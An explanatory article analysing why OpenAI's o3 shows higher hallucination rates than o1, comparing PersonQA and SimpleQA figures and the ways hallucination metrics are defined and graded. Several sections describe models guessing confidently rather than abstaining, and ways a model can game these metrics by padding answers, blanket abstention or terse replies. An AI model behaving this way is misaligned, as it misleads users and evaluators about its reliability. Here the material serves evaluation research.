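# Do reasoning models hallucinate more because they make more claims?

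## What did OpenAI report about o3, and how did it explain it?

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI published its safety tests of the models in a system card, which included results on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about people. o3 was more accurate than its predecessor o1 (0.59 versus 0.47), but its hallucination rate was about twice as high (0.33 versus 0.16). The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, with an accuracy of 0.36 and a hallucination rate of 0.48.

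OpenAI (2025) briefly explained in the system card that o3 "tends to make more claims overall". If that fully explains the doubled hallucination rate, the increase is less alarming than it looks, because a model that makes more claims will make more false ones even if each claim is as reliable as before. If it explains only part of the increase, o3 also got worse at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

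### Some terms

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example. The company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. The chatbot could have abstained (declined to give a specific answer), for example by replying "I don't know".

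A claim is one checkable factual statement. If a question asks who won a prize, the reply "Michio Sugeno" contains one claim, while a paragraph about his life might contain thirty.

Training also matters, because its final stage is the main difference between reasoning models and older chatbots. Every language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Developers then shape its behaviour, often with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, distinguish two sources for the reward. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In outcome-based training, a program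 checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or whether code passes its tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of outcome-based training. DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described a model called R1-Zero that learned from checked answers alone. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer earned a reward for being correct and another for keeping to a set format. The algorithm then took each answer's reward, subtracted the average of the group and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and all 16 keep to the format. A right answer then scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6, and the model moves towards the kind of reasoning that led to the right ones. (An "I don't know" would score −0.6 as well, which is where one proposed cause of hallucination starts.)

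Real products mix the two methods. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added preference rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. OpenAI disclosed much less about o3. The o3 system card mentions "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought" but does not describe the rewards. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a web-browsing product built on an early version of o3. That product's training tasks ranged from automatically gradable ones with known answers to open-ended ones with a grading rubric. It is therefore a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that checked answers played a large part in training o3.

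### The two sets of questions

The card in its present form reports results on PersonQA and on a second set, SimpleQA.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a public set of 4,326 short questions assembled at OpenAI, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One question is about the day on which Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified Gold. Two people had to reach the same answer to each question independently. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore hard by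 design, and a hallucination rate of 0.51 on it should not be taken as the rate in ordinary use. A grading model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

PersonQA is more obscure. OpenAI described it in the card as a dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people, and the earlier deep research card adds that the facts fall into 18 categories. The earlier card also warns that the reference answers could be out of date, so the deep research model might correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the reference list held. OpenAI concluded from such cases that the measured rate overstated how often deep research hallucinated. Some PersonQA answers are evidently lists, and a model that names more items runs a greater risk of a mismatch with the reference, whether or not those items are correct.

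OpenAI also didn't make clear whether the accuracy and hallucination rates are shares of all questions or only of attempted ones. The card describes PersonQA as a measure of accuracy "on attempted answers", but if both rates were shares of attempted answers, they should add up to roughly 1, and for o1 they add up to 0.63. Most likely both are shares of all questions, and the remainder are questions the model declined to answer.

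The o1 baseline is less stable than the press coverage suggested. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), published two months earlier, in February, gave o1 a PersonQA accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.20. OpenAI explained in the April card that it takes comparison values from the latest versions of live models, so they may differ slightly from earlier values. Against the February figures, o3's hallucination rate is still about 1.65 times that of o1, rather than double, but its lead in accuracy shrinks from 12 points to 4. OpenAI's explanation depends on o3 giving more correct answers as well as more false ones.

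### What OpenAI wrote, and what it changed

The card exists in two versions. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, copied the hallucination passage into *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* on April 21, a few days after the release. The passage then covered only PersonQA. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to its size, since smaller models "have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more". It wrote that o3's tendency to make more claims led to "more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate/hallucinated claims". The passage ended with "More research is needed to understand the cause of this result."

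The later version still bears the date April 16, 2025. OpenAI added the SimpleQA rows and a sentence in which it called the effect "minor" on SimpleQA and "more pronounced" on PersonQA, and the last line now speaks of "these results". (OpenAI's web copy of the card carries the date March 1, 2024. That is an error.)

"Minor" fairly describes the change in accuracy on SimpleQA, from 0.47 to 0.49, but it fits the rise in the hallucination rate, from 0.44 to 0.51, less well. With more than four thousand questions, a gap of seven points is far too large to be sampling noise. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the PersonQA differences are noise, because the card does not give the number of questions, and Willison could find no further details of the test.

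In both versions, the sentence about claims describes a pattern without explaining why o3 makes more claims, and OpenAI asks for more research immediately afterward. The cause might be the rewards used in training, the instructions OpenAI gives the model, or a change in how confident the model must be before it makes a claim, and the sentence is compatible with all of these.

The remark about o4-mini is also incomplete. Less knowledge explains why a small model gets fewer answers right, but not why it answers when it doesn't know. OpenAI's own researchers made this point five months later in *Why language models hallucinate*, writing that it "can be easier for a small model to know its limits". Their example was a model that knows no Māori and can say so, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

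### Three readings of "more claims"

The phrase is loose enough to cover three different changes in behaviour.

The simplest explanation is that o3 answers questions that o1 would have declined. If so, o3 should attempt more questions and give more right answers as well as more wrong ones, since some of the extra guesses will be correct. The questions o1 declined are presumably harder, so the extra answers should be wrong more often than the rest. The error rate per attempt could then rise even if o3 knows at least as much as o1 on every question. There should also be little change on a test where o1 already answered nearly everything. This is consistent with OpenAI's remark that the effect is smaller on SimpleQA, where o1's accuracy and hallucination rates add up to 0.91.

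Alternatively, o3 might put more claims into each answer, which could happen without any change in the attempt rate. Answers should then get longer and contain more false claims on average, even if the claim-level error rate (the share of all claims that are false) stays the same. The share of answers with at least one false claim would also rise. If 5 percent of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 23 percent chance of containing an error, and an answer with ten has a 40 percent chance.

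Longer answers would hardly affect SimpleQA scores. The test's grading instructions count a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. One example reply in the instructions names Barack Obama's two daughters and adds their dates of birth, which the grader has no reference for checking. Extra claims lower the score only when they contradict the reference answer, as when a reply lists a third daughter called Susan. Longer replies could lower scores more on PersonQA, which has list answers. This reading therefore also fits a small effect on SimpleQA and a larger one on PersonQA, so comparing the two tests cannot show whether the cause is longer answers or more frequent ones.

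The remaining possibility is that o3 makes the same guesses as o1 but hedges them less. For example, o1 might have written "it may have been 1987, but I am not certain" where o3 writes "1987". That would be worse for users, because the hedge was useful information, but whether a test detects it depends on the grading. Wei and colleagues told their SimpleQA grader to mark a wrong answer as incorrect even if it is hedged, and to accept a hedged right one, so a loss of hedging should leave SimpleQA scores almost unchanged. The exception is vague numbers. If the true figure is 120,000, "around 100k" counts as not attempted while "113k" counts as wrong, so a model that stops rounding its guesses will make more errors. How the PersonQA grader treats hedges is not public.

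The card's numbers are most relevant to the plainest of these readings, because they are rates of right and wrong answers to questions. The table doesn't include claim counts, answer lengths or any measure of confidence. OpenAI may have had such data when it chose the word "claims", but it published none, and the card contains no direct evidence that o3 makes more claims per answer.

### The reaction

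Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* credited TechCrunch with first reporting the PersonQA figures and repeated the explanation that o3 makes more claims, both correct and incorrect. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s leading models keep making things up* also quoted OpenAI's explanation, and took the 33 percent to be a share of all questions. The OECD filed the story in its public log of AI incidents as an "AI Hazard" under the title *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025). Willison found the jump from 0.16 to 0.33 interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines.

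In early May the New York Times turned the result into a story about reasoning models in general, which The Star reprinted in full as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). The reporters cited the SimpleQA figures, so the longer version of the card was probably out by then. They also cited tests by the company Vectara, which has chatbots summarise news articles and measures how often they invent something. Several leading companies had reduced their rates to 1 or 2 percent, but o3's rate was 6.8 percent and DeepSeek R1's was 14.3 percent. Models seldom have reason to decline to summarise an article, so a greater readiness to answer probably doesn't explain those rates, but longer summaries with more claims might.

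OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told the Times that hallucinations "are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", but acknowledged "the higher rates of hallucination we saw in o3 and o4-mini". Both statements are consistent with OpenAI's data. The widely reported comparison is between two reasoning models, so it cannot show that reasoning itself causes more hallucination. In the February card, GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model without the long chain of thought, had a PersonQA hallucination rate of 0.52, well above o3's. (Techzine gave GPT-4o's rate as 30 percent, which does not match the card.) GPT-4.5, also not a reasoning model, had a rate of 0.19.

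In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), a defender of the technology identified as Sanders disputed the Times story on other grounds. Sanders argued that a model like o3 guesses repeatedly until it has a satisfactory answer, and will hallucinate more because "it's going to take more swings at the plate". This resembles OpenAI's explanation but differs from it, because a guess made while thinking is not a claim to the user and adds to the hallucination rate only if it reaches the final answer.

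Later research has not settled the general question the Times raised. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also continuing disagreement about models that have completed all the training that follows initial text prediction. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models at the edge of their knowledge, reasoning models had higher hallucination rates, but allowing more thinking did not raise the rate.

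## How can the same answers give different hallucination rates?

Every hallucination rate is a count of errors divided by a denominator, which differs between sources. For short questions, the denominator may be all the questions or only those the model attempted. For long answers, it may be the number of claims or the number of whole answers. The choice matters most when one model answers more often or writes more than another, which is the difference OpenAI described between o3 and o1.

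### Short answers

Suppose a model is asked 100 short factual questions. It gets c = 50 right and w = 20 wrong, and abstains on the remaining a = 30. The table scores these answers on five measures. In the last two columns, the model also answers 20 of the 30 questions it had declined. In one case it has learned all 20 answers, and in the other it guesses and gets 8 right and 12 wrong.

| Measure | Formula | Original answers | Learns 20 answers | Guesses on 20 questions |
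|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + w + a) | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Wrong-answer rate | w / (c + w + a) | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Error per attempt | w / (c + w) | 29% | 22% | 36% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | w / (w + a) | 40% | 67% | 76% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) / (c + w + a) | +30 | +50 | +26 |

A journalist could truthfully report the original model's hallucination rate as 20, 29 or 40 percent, depending on the measure. The wrong-answer rate (20 percent) is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. Error per attempt (29 percent) is the share of its answers that were wrong. The Omniscience rate (40 percent) is the share of the 50 questions it failed to get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, so it does not mean that two in five of the model's answers were false.

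The Omniscience rate also rises in both altered columns, including the one where the model learned more and gave no extra wrong answers. The denominator excludes right answers, so the same 20 errors make up a larger share of what remains. Excluding them is reasonable because it removes the advantage a knowledgeable model has from getting fewer chances to be wrong. But a rise in this rate doesn't by itself show that a model has started to guess.

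The rate comes from a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It then revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The models work without web search and are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

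A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA has no partially correct category. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty is not attempted. Partially correct answers (p) count zero in the net score but are included in the denominator of the hallucination rate, w / (p + w + a). A stricter grader can therefore lower the hallucination rate. If it moved 5 of the original model's 50 right answers into the partially correct category, that model's rate would fall from 40 to 36 percent.

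The current version of AA-Omniscience, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected ambiguous ones, and added new ones. It also replaced the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new set, which the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, attributes to the change of questions. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

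The company also includes accuracy and the hallucination rate in its overall Intelligence Index, with weights of 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for one minus the hallucination rate. A model with 80 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 8 abstentions gets 10.00 points from these two components. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, it gets 9.94. The extra right answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy, but it also raises the hallucination rate by shrinking its denominator, which subtracts 0.16.

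### The price of a wrong answer

The net score is one case of a general penalty score, c − L × w, where L is the number of points deducted for a wrong answer. If a model has probability q of being right, it scores q − L(1 − q) points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering raises its expected score only when q is greater than L / (1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answer only above this confidence | Score, original answers | Score, guesses on 20 questions |
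|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 58 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 26 |
| 3 | 75% | −10 | −38 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | −230 |

The 20 guesses were right 40 percent of the time, so they raise the score only if L is below two thirds. At L = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. OpenAI's paper *Why language models hallucinate* proves more generally that abstaining is never the best response on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

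Their remedy is to write the rule into each question. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t / (1 − t) points for a mistake, which is the same rule with L written in terms of t. (They give the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2, but their own formula gives 3.) India's JEE and NEET exams already deduct points for wrong answers and tell candidates so in the instructions, as the American SAT once did. Stating the threshold matters because no one policy is best for every penalty. A model that guesses freely scores well at L = 0 and badly at L = 9, so a model needs to know the penalty to decide correctly when to guess.

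The same difficulty arises in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a reward with one fixed penalty trains the model to have a single level of caution, which users cannot then adjust.

Wei and colleagues discussed a SimpleQA penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer. A model would then score above zero only if more than 90 percent of its attempted answers were right, and none of the models they tested managed that. They also reported an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are right, and warned that a model can always raise it by guessing when it is more than 50 percent sure. Guessing can help at lower confidence too. With c correct answers, w wrong answers and a abstentions, the F-score equals 2c / (2c + 2w + a). Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the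 numerator if the guess is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever the model's confidence exceeds half its current F-score. This threshold is lower for weaker models, so a model with an F-score of 40 percent gains from any guess with more than a 20 percent chance of being right.

### Long answers

A grader has to split a biography or an explanation into claims before checking it. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", or single claims, and other annotators checked the relevant ones against English Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40 percent of those sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. An answer's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports,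 and a system's score is the average over its answers, excluding abstentions. ChatGPT scored 58 percent.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which language models split the text into facts and judge each one using retrieved Wikipedia passages. LongFact, released in 2024, extended the approach beyond biographies, with prompts written by GPT-4 about objects and concepts in 38 topics. Its grader, called SAFE, splits an answer into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, discards irrelevant ones and checks the rest with Google Search. According to *FactAlign* (2024), the SAFE procedure also adds a request to every prompt for as many details and examples as possible. The length of a LongFact answer is therefore partly due to that request, and may be a poor guide to how much the model writes when nobody asks for detail.

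This process yields both the claim-level error rate and the response-level error rate, the share of answers with at least one false claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both for prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, but it includes minor errors in the claim-level rate and only major ones in the response-level rate. GPT-5's reasoning model had a 65 percent lower claim-level rate than o3 and 78 percent fewer answers with a major error.

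The claim-level rate can be calculated in two ways. Suppose a model gives one answer with 2 claims, both true, and another with 20 claims, 5 of them false. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 5 in 22, or 23 percent. Averaging the two answers' own rates, as FActScore does, gives 12.5 percent. If a model's longer answers tend to have higher error rates, the average will be lower than the pooled rate.

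Graders also often mark a claim "false" only because they found no support for it. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people check 320 claims from model answers against search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted just under 3 percent, and were inconclusive for the rest. Because contradictions were so rare, their automatic grader counts contradicted and inconclusive claims together as "unsupported". Only about 6 percent of the unsupported claims in their sample were contradicted by the search results. A model that writes about obscure subjects will do badly on such a test even when its claims are true.

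None of these rates gives credit for saying more. LongFact's answer to this was F1@K, which combines precision (P, the share of claims that are supported) with a form of recall (R, coverage of what the answer should contain). True recall would need a list of every fact that belongs in a good answer, and as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, such a list is usually impossible to make. So the tester picks a number K, the number of supported claims beyond which a reader no longer cares about getting more. If an answer has S supported claims, then R is S / K, up to a maximum of 1, and

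F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

or zero if the answer has no supported claims.

F1@K depends on the choice of K, and papers set it differently. *FactAlign* used 100, while Song and colleagues used the median number of claims in all the models' answers on a given kind of task. With a median, adding a few wordy models to the comparison raises K and lowers the scores of terse models whose answers have not changed. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. Separate figures are easier to interpret, though F1@K was still in use in 2026, for example in *Only Say What You Know*.

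### A reversal

Errors per claim and errors per answer can rank two models differently. Suppose one model makes 4 claims per answer and gets 10 percent of them wrong, while another makes 12 claims per answer and gets 7 percent wrong. The second model has the lower error rate per claim, but it averages 0.84 errors per answer, compared with 0.4 for the first.

| | 4 claims, 10% error | 12 claims, 7% error |
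|---|---|---|
| Claim-level error rate | 10% | 7% |
| False claims per answer | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 34% | 58% |
| F1@10 for a typical answer | 0.51 | 0.96 |

A smaller share of the second model's claims are false, but its answers contain twice as many false claims and are far more likely to include at least one. The second model scores much higher on F1@10 because the first model's short answers contain only 3.6 supported claims on average, well below the target of 10.

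If each claim is false with probability e and errors are independent, all n claims are true with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false claim, shown in the third row, is therefore 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For the two models this is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34 and 1 − 0.93¹² = 0.58.

Real errors are not independent. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were wrong more often, and attributed this partly to earlier errors causing later ones. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get a whole paragraph wrong. Subjects also differ in difficulty, and ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80 to 16 percent as the people became more obscure. Suppose the second model's error rate is 1 percent on half its subjects and 13 percent on the other half. The average is still 7 percent, but the share of answers with a false claim drops from 58 to 46 percent, because more of the errors fall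 in answers that were likely to contain one anyway.

The average number of false claims per answer, n × e, does not depend on whether errors are independent, and it limits what the response-level rate can be. That rate equals the average number of false claims per answer divided by the average number in answers that have any. With 0.84 false claims per answer, the second model's rate is 84 percent if each faulty answer contains exactly one error, and 7 percent if every claim in each faulty answer is false. At four errors per faulty answer, the rate is 21 percent, which is lower than the first model's 34 percent, so the reversal disappears. Measuring a response-level rate therefore requires counting real answers, because the formula gives only an estimate.

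### How to get a good score without being reliable

The easiest way for a model to lower its hallucination rate is to decline to answer. A model that declines every question has a wrong-answer rate, an Omniscience hallucination rate and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested, though all of those models attempted at least 42 percent of the questions. Error per attempt is undefined for a model that never answers, but it is zero for a model that answers one question and gets it right. Of the five measures, only accuracy gives a silent model a bad score, and it is also the only one that doesn't penalize wrong guesses. FActScore leaves out abstentions, so a model could raise its score by declining to write about obscure people.

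Padding answers with easy facts lowers the claim-level rate. The first model's answers average 4 claims, 0.4 of them false. Adding 12 facts that nobody could get wrong to each answer would lower the claim-level rate from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. The response-level rate would stay at 34 percent, and the reader would be just as misinformed. Padding also improves F1@K, because the added facts raise precision and, until the answer reaches K supported claims, recall.

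A grader can itself pad the number of claims by splitting an answer poorly. Song and colleagues showed that SAFE had split a remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place." Annotators who compared SAFE's lists of claims with those from Song and colleagues' own method preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

Very short answers lower the response-level rate. If the second model cut its answers from twelve claims to one, its rate would fall from 58 to 7 percent with no gain in knowledge. A test can prevent this by also requiring complete answers. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, gives no credit for a task if the model's documents contain any material hallucination, but it also requires them to meet every item on a checklist of 44 to 90 criteria, which a one-line memo would fail to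 do. For FActScore, Min and colleagues recommend the simpler step of publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts next to the score.

### How reliable are the graders?

Language models do nearly all of this grading, and they do it well for short answers with a single reference. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA replies and disagreed with the grader on 2. They estimated that about 3 percent of the questions were faulty, for instance because reputable sources disagree about the answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) used a language model to judge 500 facts and found it 92 percent accurate on short answers and 94 percent accurate on long ones.

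Free-form text is usually harder to grade, even for people. Pairs of human annotators in the FActScore study agreed on 96 percent of InstructGPT's facts but only 88 percent of those from Perplexity AI, which uses web search. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that its web-connected grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75 percent of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors the people had missed. This is plausible, since checking claims is tedious and the grader can search the web for each one. But OpenAI did not say how often the grader was right, and the comparison can't show how many claims the grader failed to extract, because people judged only the ones it had.

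OpenAI used a different set-up for prompts from LongFact and FActScore. In it, o3 listed the claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, marking each one true, false or unsure. This meant that o3 graded its own answers as well as GPT-5's. Any bias towards its own answers would have narrowed GPT-5's lead, so such bias cannot explain that lead.

A grader's errors distort the measured hallucination rate more when they lean one way than when they are random. The best variants of the automatic FActScore grader were less reliable on single facts, but their overall scores came within 2 percentage points of the human scores because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancelled out. ChatGPT judged individual facts better, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones, so it tended to score systems too high.

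Longer answers also give the grader more chances to raise a false alarm, which increases the response-level rate. If a grader wrongly marks 5 percent of true claims as false, two models that never make a mistake will both have a measured claim-level rate of 5 percent. But if one model writes 4 claims per answer and the other 12, and the false alarms are independent, the grader will find an "error" in 19 percent of the first model's answers and 46 percent of the second's. Comparing response-level rates fairly between a terse model and a wordy one therefore requires the grader's false-alarm rate, which can't be calculated from a figure like 75 percent agreement or 94 percent accuracy.

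## How much of the gap between o3 and o1 do extra answers explain?

The simplest reading of "more claims" is that o3 answers questions o1 would have declined. OpenAI's published rates allow a partial test of this. If every question is counted as a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, the abstention rate can be found by subtracting the published rates of right and wrong answers from 100%. The results below use the rates in the o3 system card.

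| Per 100 questions | PersonQA, o1 | PersonQA, o3 | SimpleQA, o1 | SimpleQA, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 59 | 47 | 49 |
| Wrong | 16 | 33 | 44 | 51 |
| Declined | 37 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Attempted | 63 | 92 | 91 | 100 |
| Error per attempt | 25% | 36% | 48% | 51% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered 92 of every 100 questions, while o1 answered 63. o3's answers were also wrong more often. At o1's error rate per answer, 92 answers would have included about 23 wrong ones, but o3 gave 33.

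### Is the denominator right?

These figures depend on both rates being shares of all questions, as they are for SimpleQA. In September 2025, OpenAI published o4-mini's SimpleQA results with abstentions included: 24 percent right, 75 percent wrong and 1 percent declined. Earlier, Wei and colleagues found that o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, got 8 percent of the questions right and 63 percent wrong, so 89 percent of its attempted answers were wrong. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) lists o1-mini's SimpleQA hallucination rate as 0.60, which is much closer to the 63 percent of all questions than to the 89 percent of attempted answers.

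For PersonQA, we can only infer that the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, but the inference is fairly safe. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as "did the model answer the question incorrectly" for both PersonQA and SimpleQA. OpenAI also says PersonQA measures accuracy "on attempted answers", but this is weak evidence against the inference because OpenAI describes SimpleQA in almost the same words. There is no PersonQA table that lists abstentions. Some PersonQA questions also have lists as answers, and if the grader has a category for partly right lists, o1 partly answered some of the 37 questions it seems to have declined.

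o3 would look worse if the PersonQA hallucination rate were a share of attempted answers rather than of all questions. In that case, o1 would have attempted 56 questions in 100 and o3 88. The error rate per attempt would have roughly doubled from o1 to o3, from 16 to 33 percent, instead of rising from 25 to 36 percent.

### Splitting the 17 points

The number of wrong answers is the number of attempts multiplied by the share of attempts that are wrong. Both were higher for o3 than for o1 on PersonQA, so o3 gave 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions. To divide the 17 between the two factors, one can change the number of attempts first and then the error rate, or the reverse.

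| PersonQA | Due to more attempts | Due to more errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts change first | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Error rate changes first | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| Average of the two | 8.9 | 8.1 |

In the first row, the 29 extra attempts have o1's error rate of 25 percent, which adds about 7 wrong answers. Raising the error rate by 10 percentage points across all 92 attempts then adds about 10 more. The second row applies o3's higher error rate to o1's 63 attempts first, then adds the 29 extra attempts at that same rate.

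The rows differ by 3 points because 3 of the wrong answers would disappear if either the number of attempts or the error rate had stayed at o1's level. The data give no basis for assigning these answers to one cause, and averaging the two orders splits them equally only by convention. Extra attempts therefore account for 43 or 61 percent of the increase, depending on the order, and a critic of o3 could truthfully cite the lower figure and a defender the higher.

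On SimpleQA, extra attempts account for about 4.5 of the 7 additional wrong answers, and the higher error rate per attempt accounts for about 2.5. The order in which the two changes are counted hardly affects this split, because the error rate per attempt rose by less than 3 percentage points.

### What the extra answers were worth

On PersonQA, o3 made 29 more attempts than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so about 59 percent of the net addition was wrong. On SimpleQA, it made 9 more, with 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones, so about 78 percent was wrong. OpenAI rounded its rates to two decimals, so the true shares could be anywhere from 55 to 62 percent on PersonQA and from 67 to 89 percent on SimpleQA.

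These are net figures, so they don't show that o3 got 17 of 29 particular questions wrong. It may also have corrected some of o1's mistakes and made new ones. Still, on both tests the net additional answers were much less accurate than o1's answers. OpenAI is right that making more claims led to more of both accurate and inaccurate ones, but most of the net increase was in inaccurate claims.

### Harder questions raise the error rate by themselves

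The extra attempts may themselves raise the error rate per attempt, although the split treats the two as separate changes. A model that declines some questions presumably declines those it is least sure of, so those are the ones it starts answering when it becomes more willing to answer.

The table shows 100 questions for an invented model, sorted into five groups of 20 by how confident the model is in its best answer. In each row, the last three columns give the totals if the model answers that group and every group above it.

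| Confidence | Right in group | Wrong in group | Total right | Total wrong | Error per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 35 | 5 | 13% |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 47 | 13 | 22% |
| 40% | 8 | 12 | 55 | 25 | 31% |
| 15% | 3 | 17 | 58 | 42 | 42% |

If the model answers only when it is more than 50 percent confident, it attempts 60 questions and gets 13 wrong. If the threshold drops to 30 percent, it attempts 80 and gets 25 wrong. Its error rate per attempt rises from 22 to 31 percent, although its knowledge and its first 60 answers have not changed.

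The split is misleading for this model. With attempts changing first, it assigns 4 of the 12 additional wrong answers to extra attempts and 8 to a higher error rate, but all 12 came from the 20 extra questions. Although the arithmetic is correct, the 8 assigned to the error rate don't show that the model became less reliable.

The same totals could also come from a model that did get worse. Suppose a new version attempts the same 80 questions and gets only 42 of the original 60 right, instead of 47, but gets 13 of the additional 20 right. It also ends up with 55 right and 25 wrong. This version has lost some of the old one's knowledge and gained other knowledge, but no measure computed from the totals can distinguish it from a version that still gets 47 of the original 60 right.

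o3 and o1 are in the same position. o3 could have repeated all of o1's answers on PersonQA, right and wrong, and then attempted 29 of the 37 questions that o1 declined, getting 12 right. That would be a pure change of threshold, and it reproduces the published figures exactly. But o3 could also have got 5 of o1's 47 right answers wrong and 17 of the 29 new questions right, which gives the same totals. The totals even permit the absurd case in which o3 got all 29 new questions right and made all 33 of its mistakes on questions that o1 had attempted.

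Selection probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise in error per attempt. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), which studies systems that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold, notes that lowering the threshold usually raises the error rate. A language model's confidence is also some guide to whether its answer is right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in SimpleQA answers, and separately asked each question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer came up. Accuracy rose with both measures. The stated confidence was consistently too high, but for o1-preview, an early release of o1, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being right.

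However, they did not test o3, and a model can decline questions for reasons other than doubt. PersonQA is about people, so o1 might have declined some questions out of caution about personal information. If so, those questions may not have been hard, and o3's extra answers should have been more accurate than they were.

### o4-mini

A lower threshold can add right answers but can't take any away, so if a model attempts more questions and gets fewer right, something other than its threshold must have changed. o3 didn't show this pattern on either test, but o4-mini did on PersonQA. Per 100 questions, o4-mini got 36 right and 48 wrong, while o1 got 47 right and 16 wrong. o4-mini therefore attempted 21 more questions than o1, yet it got wrong or declined at least 11 of the questions that o1 got right.

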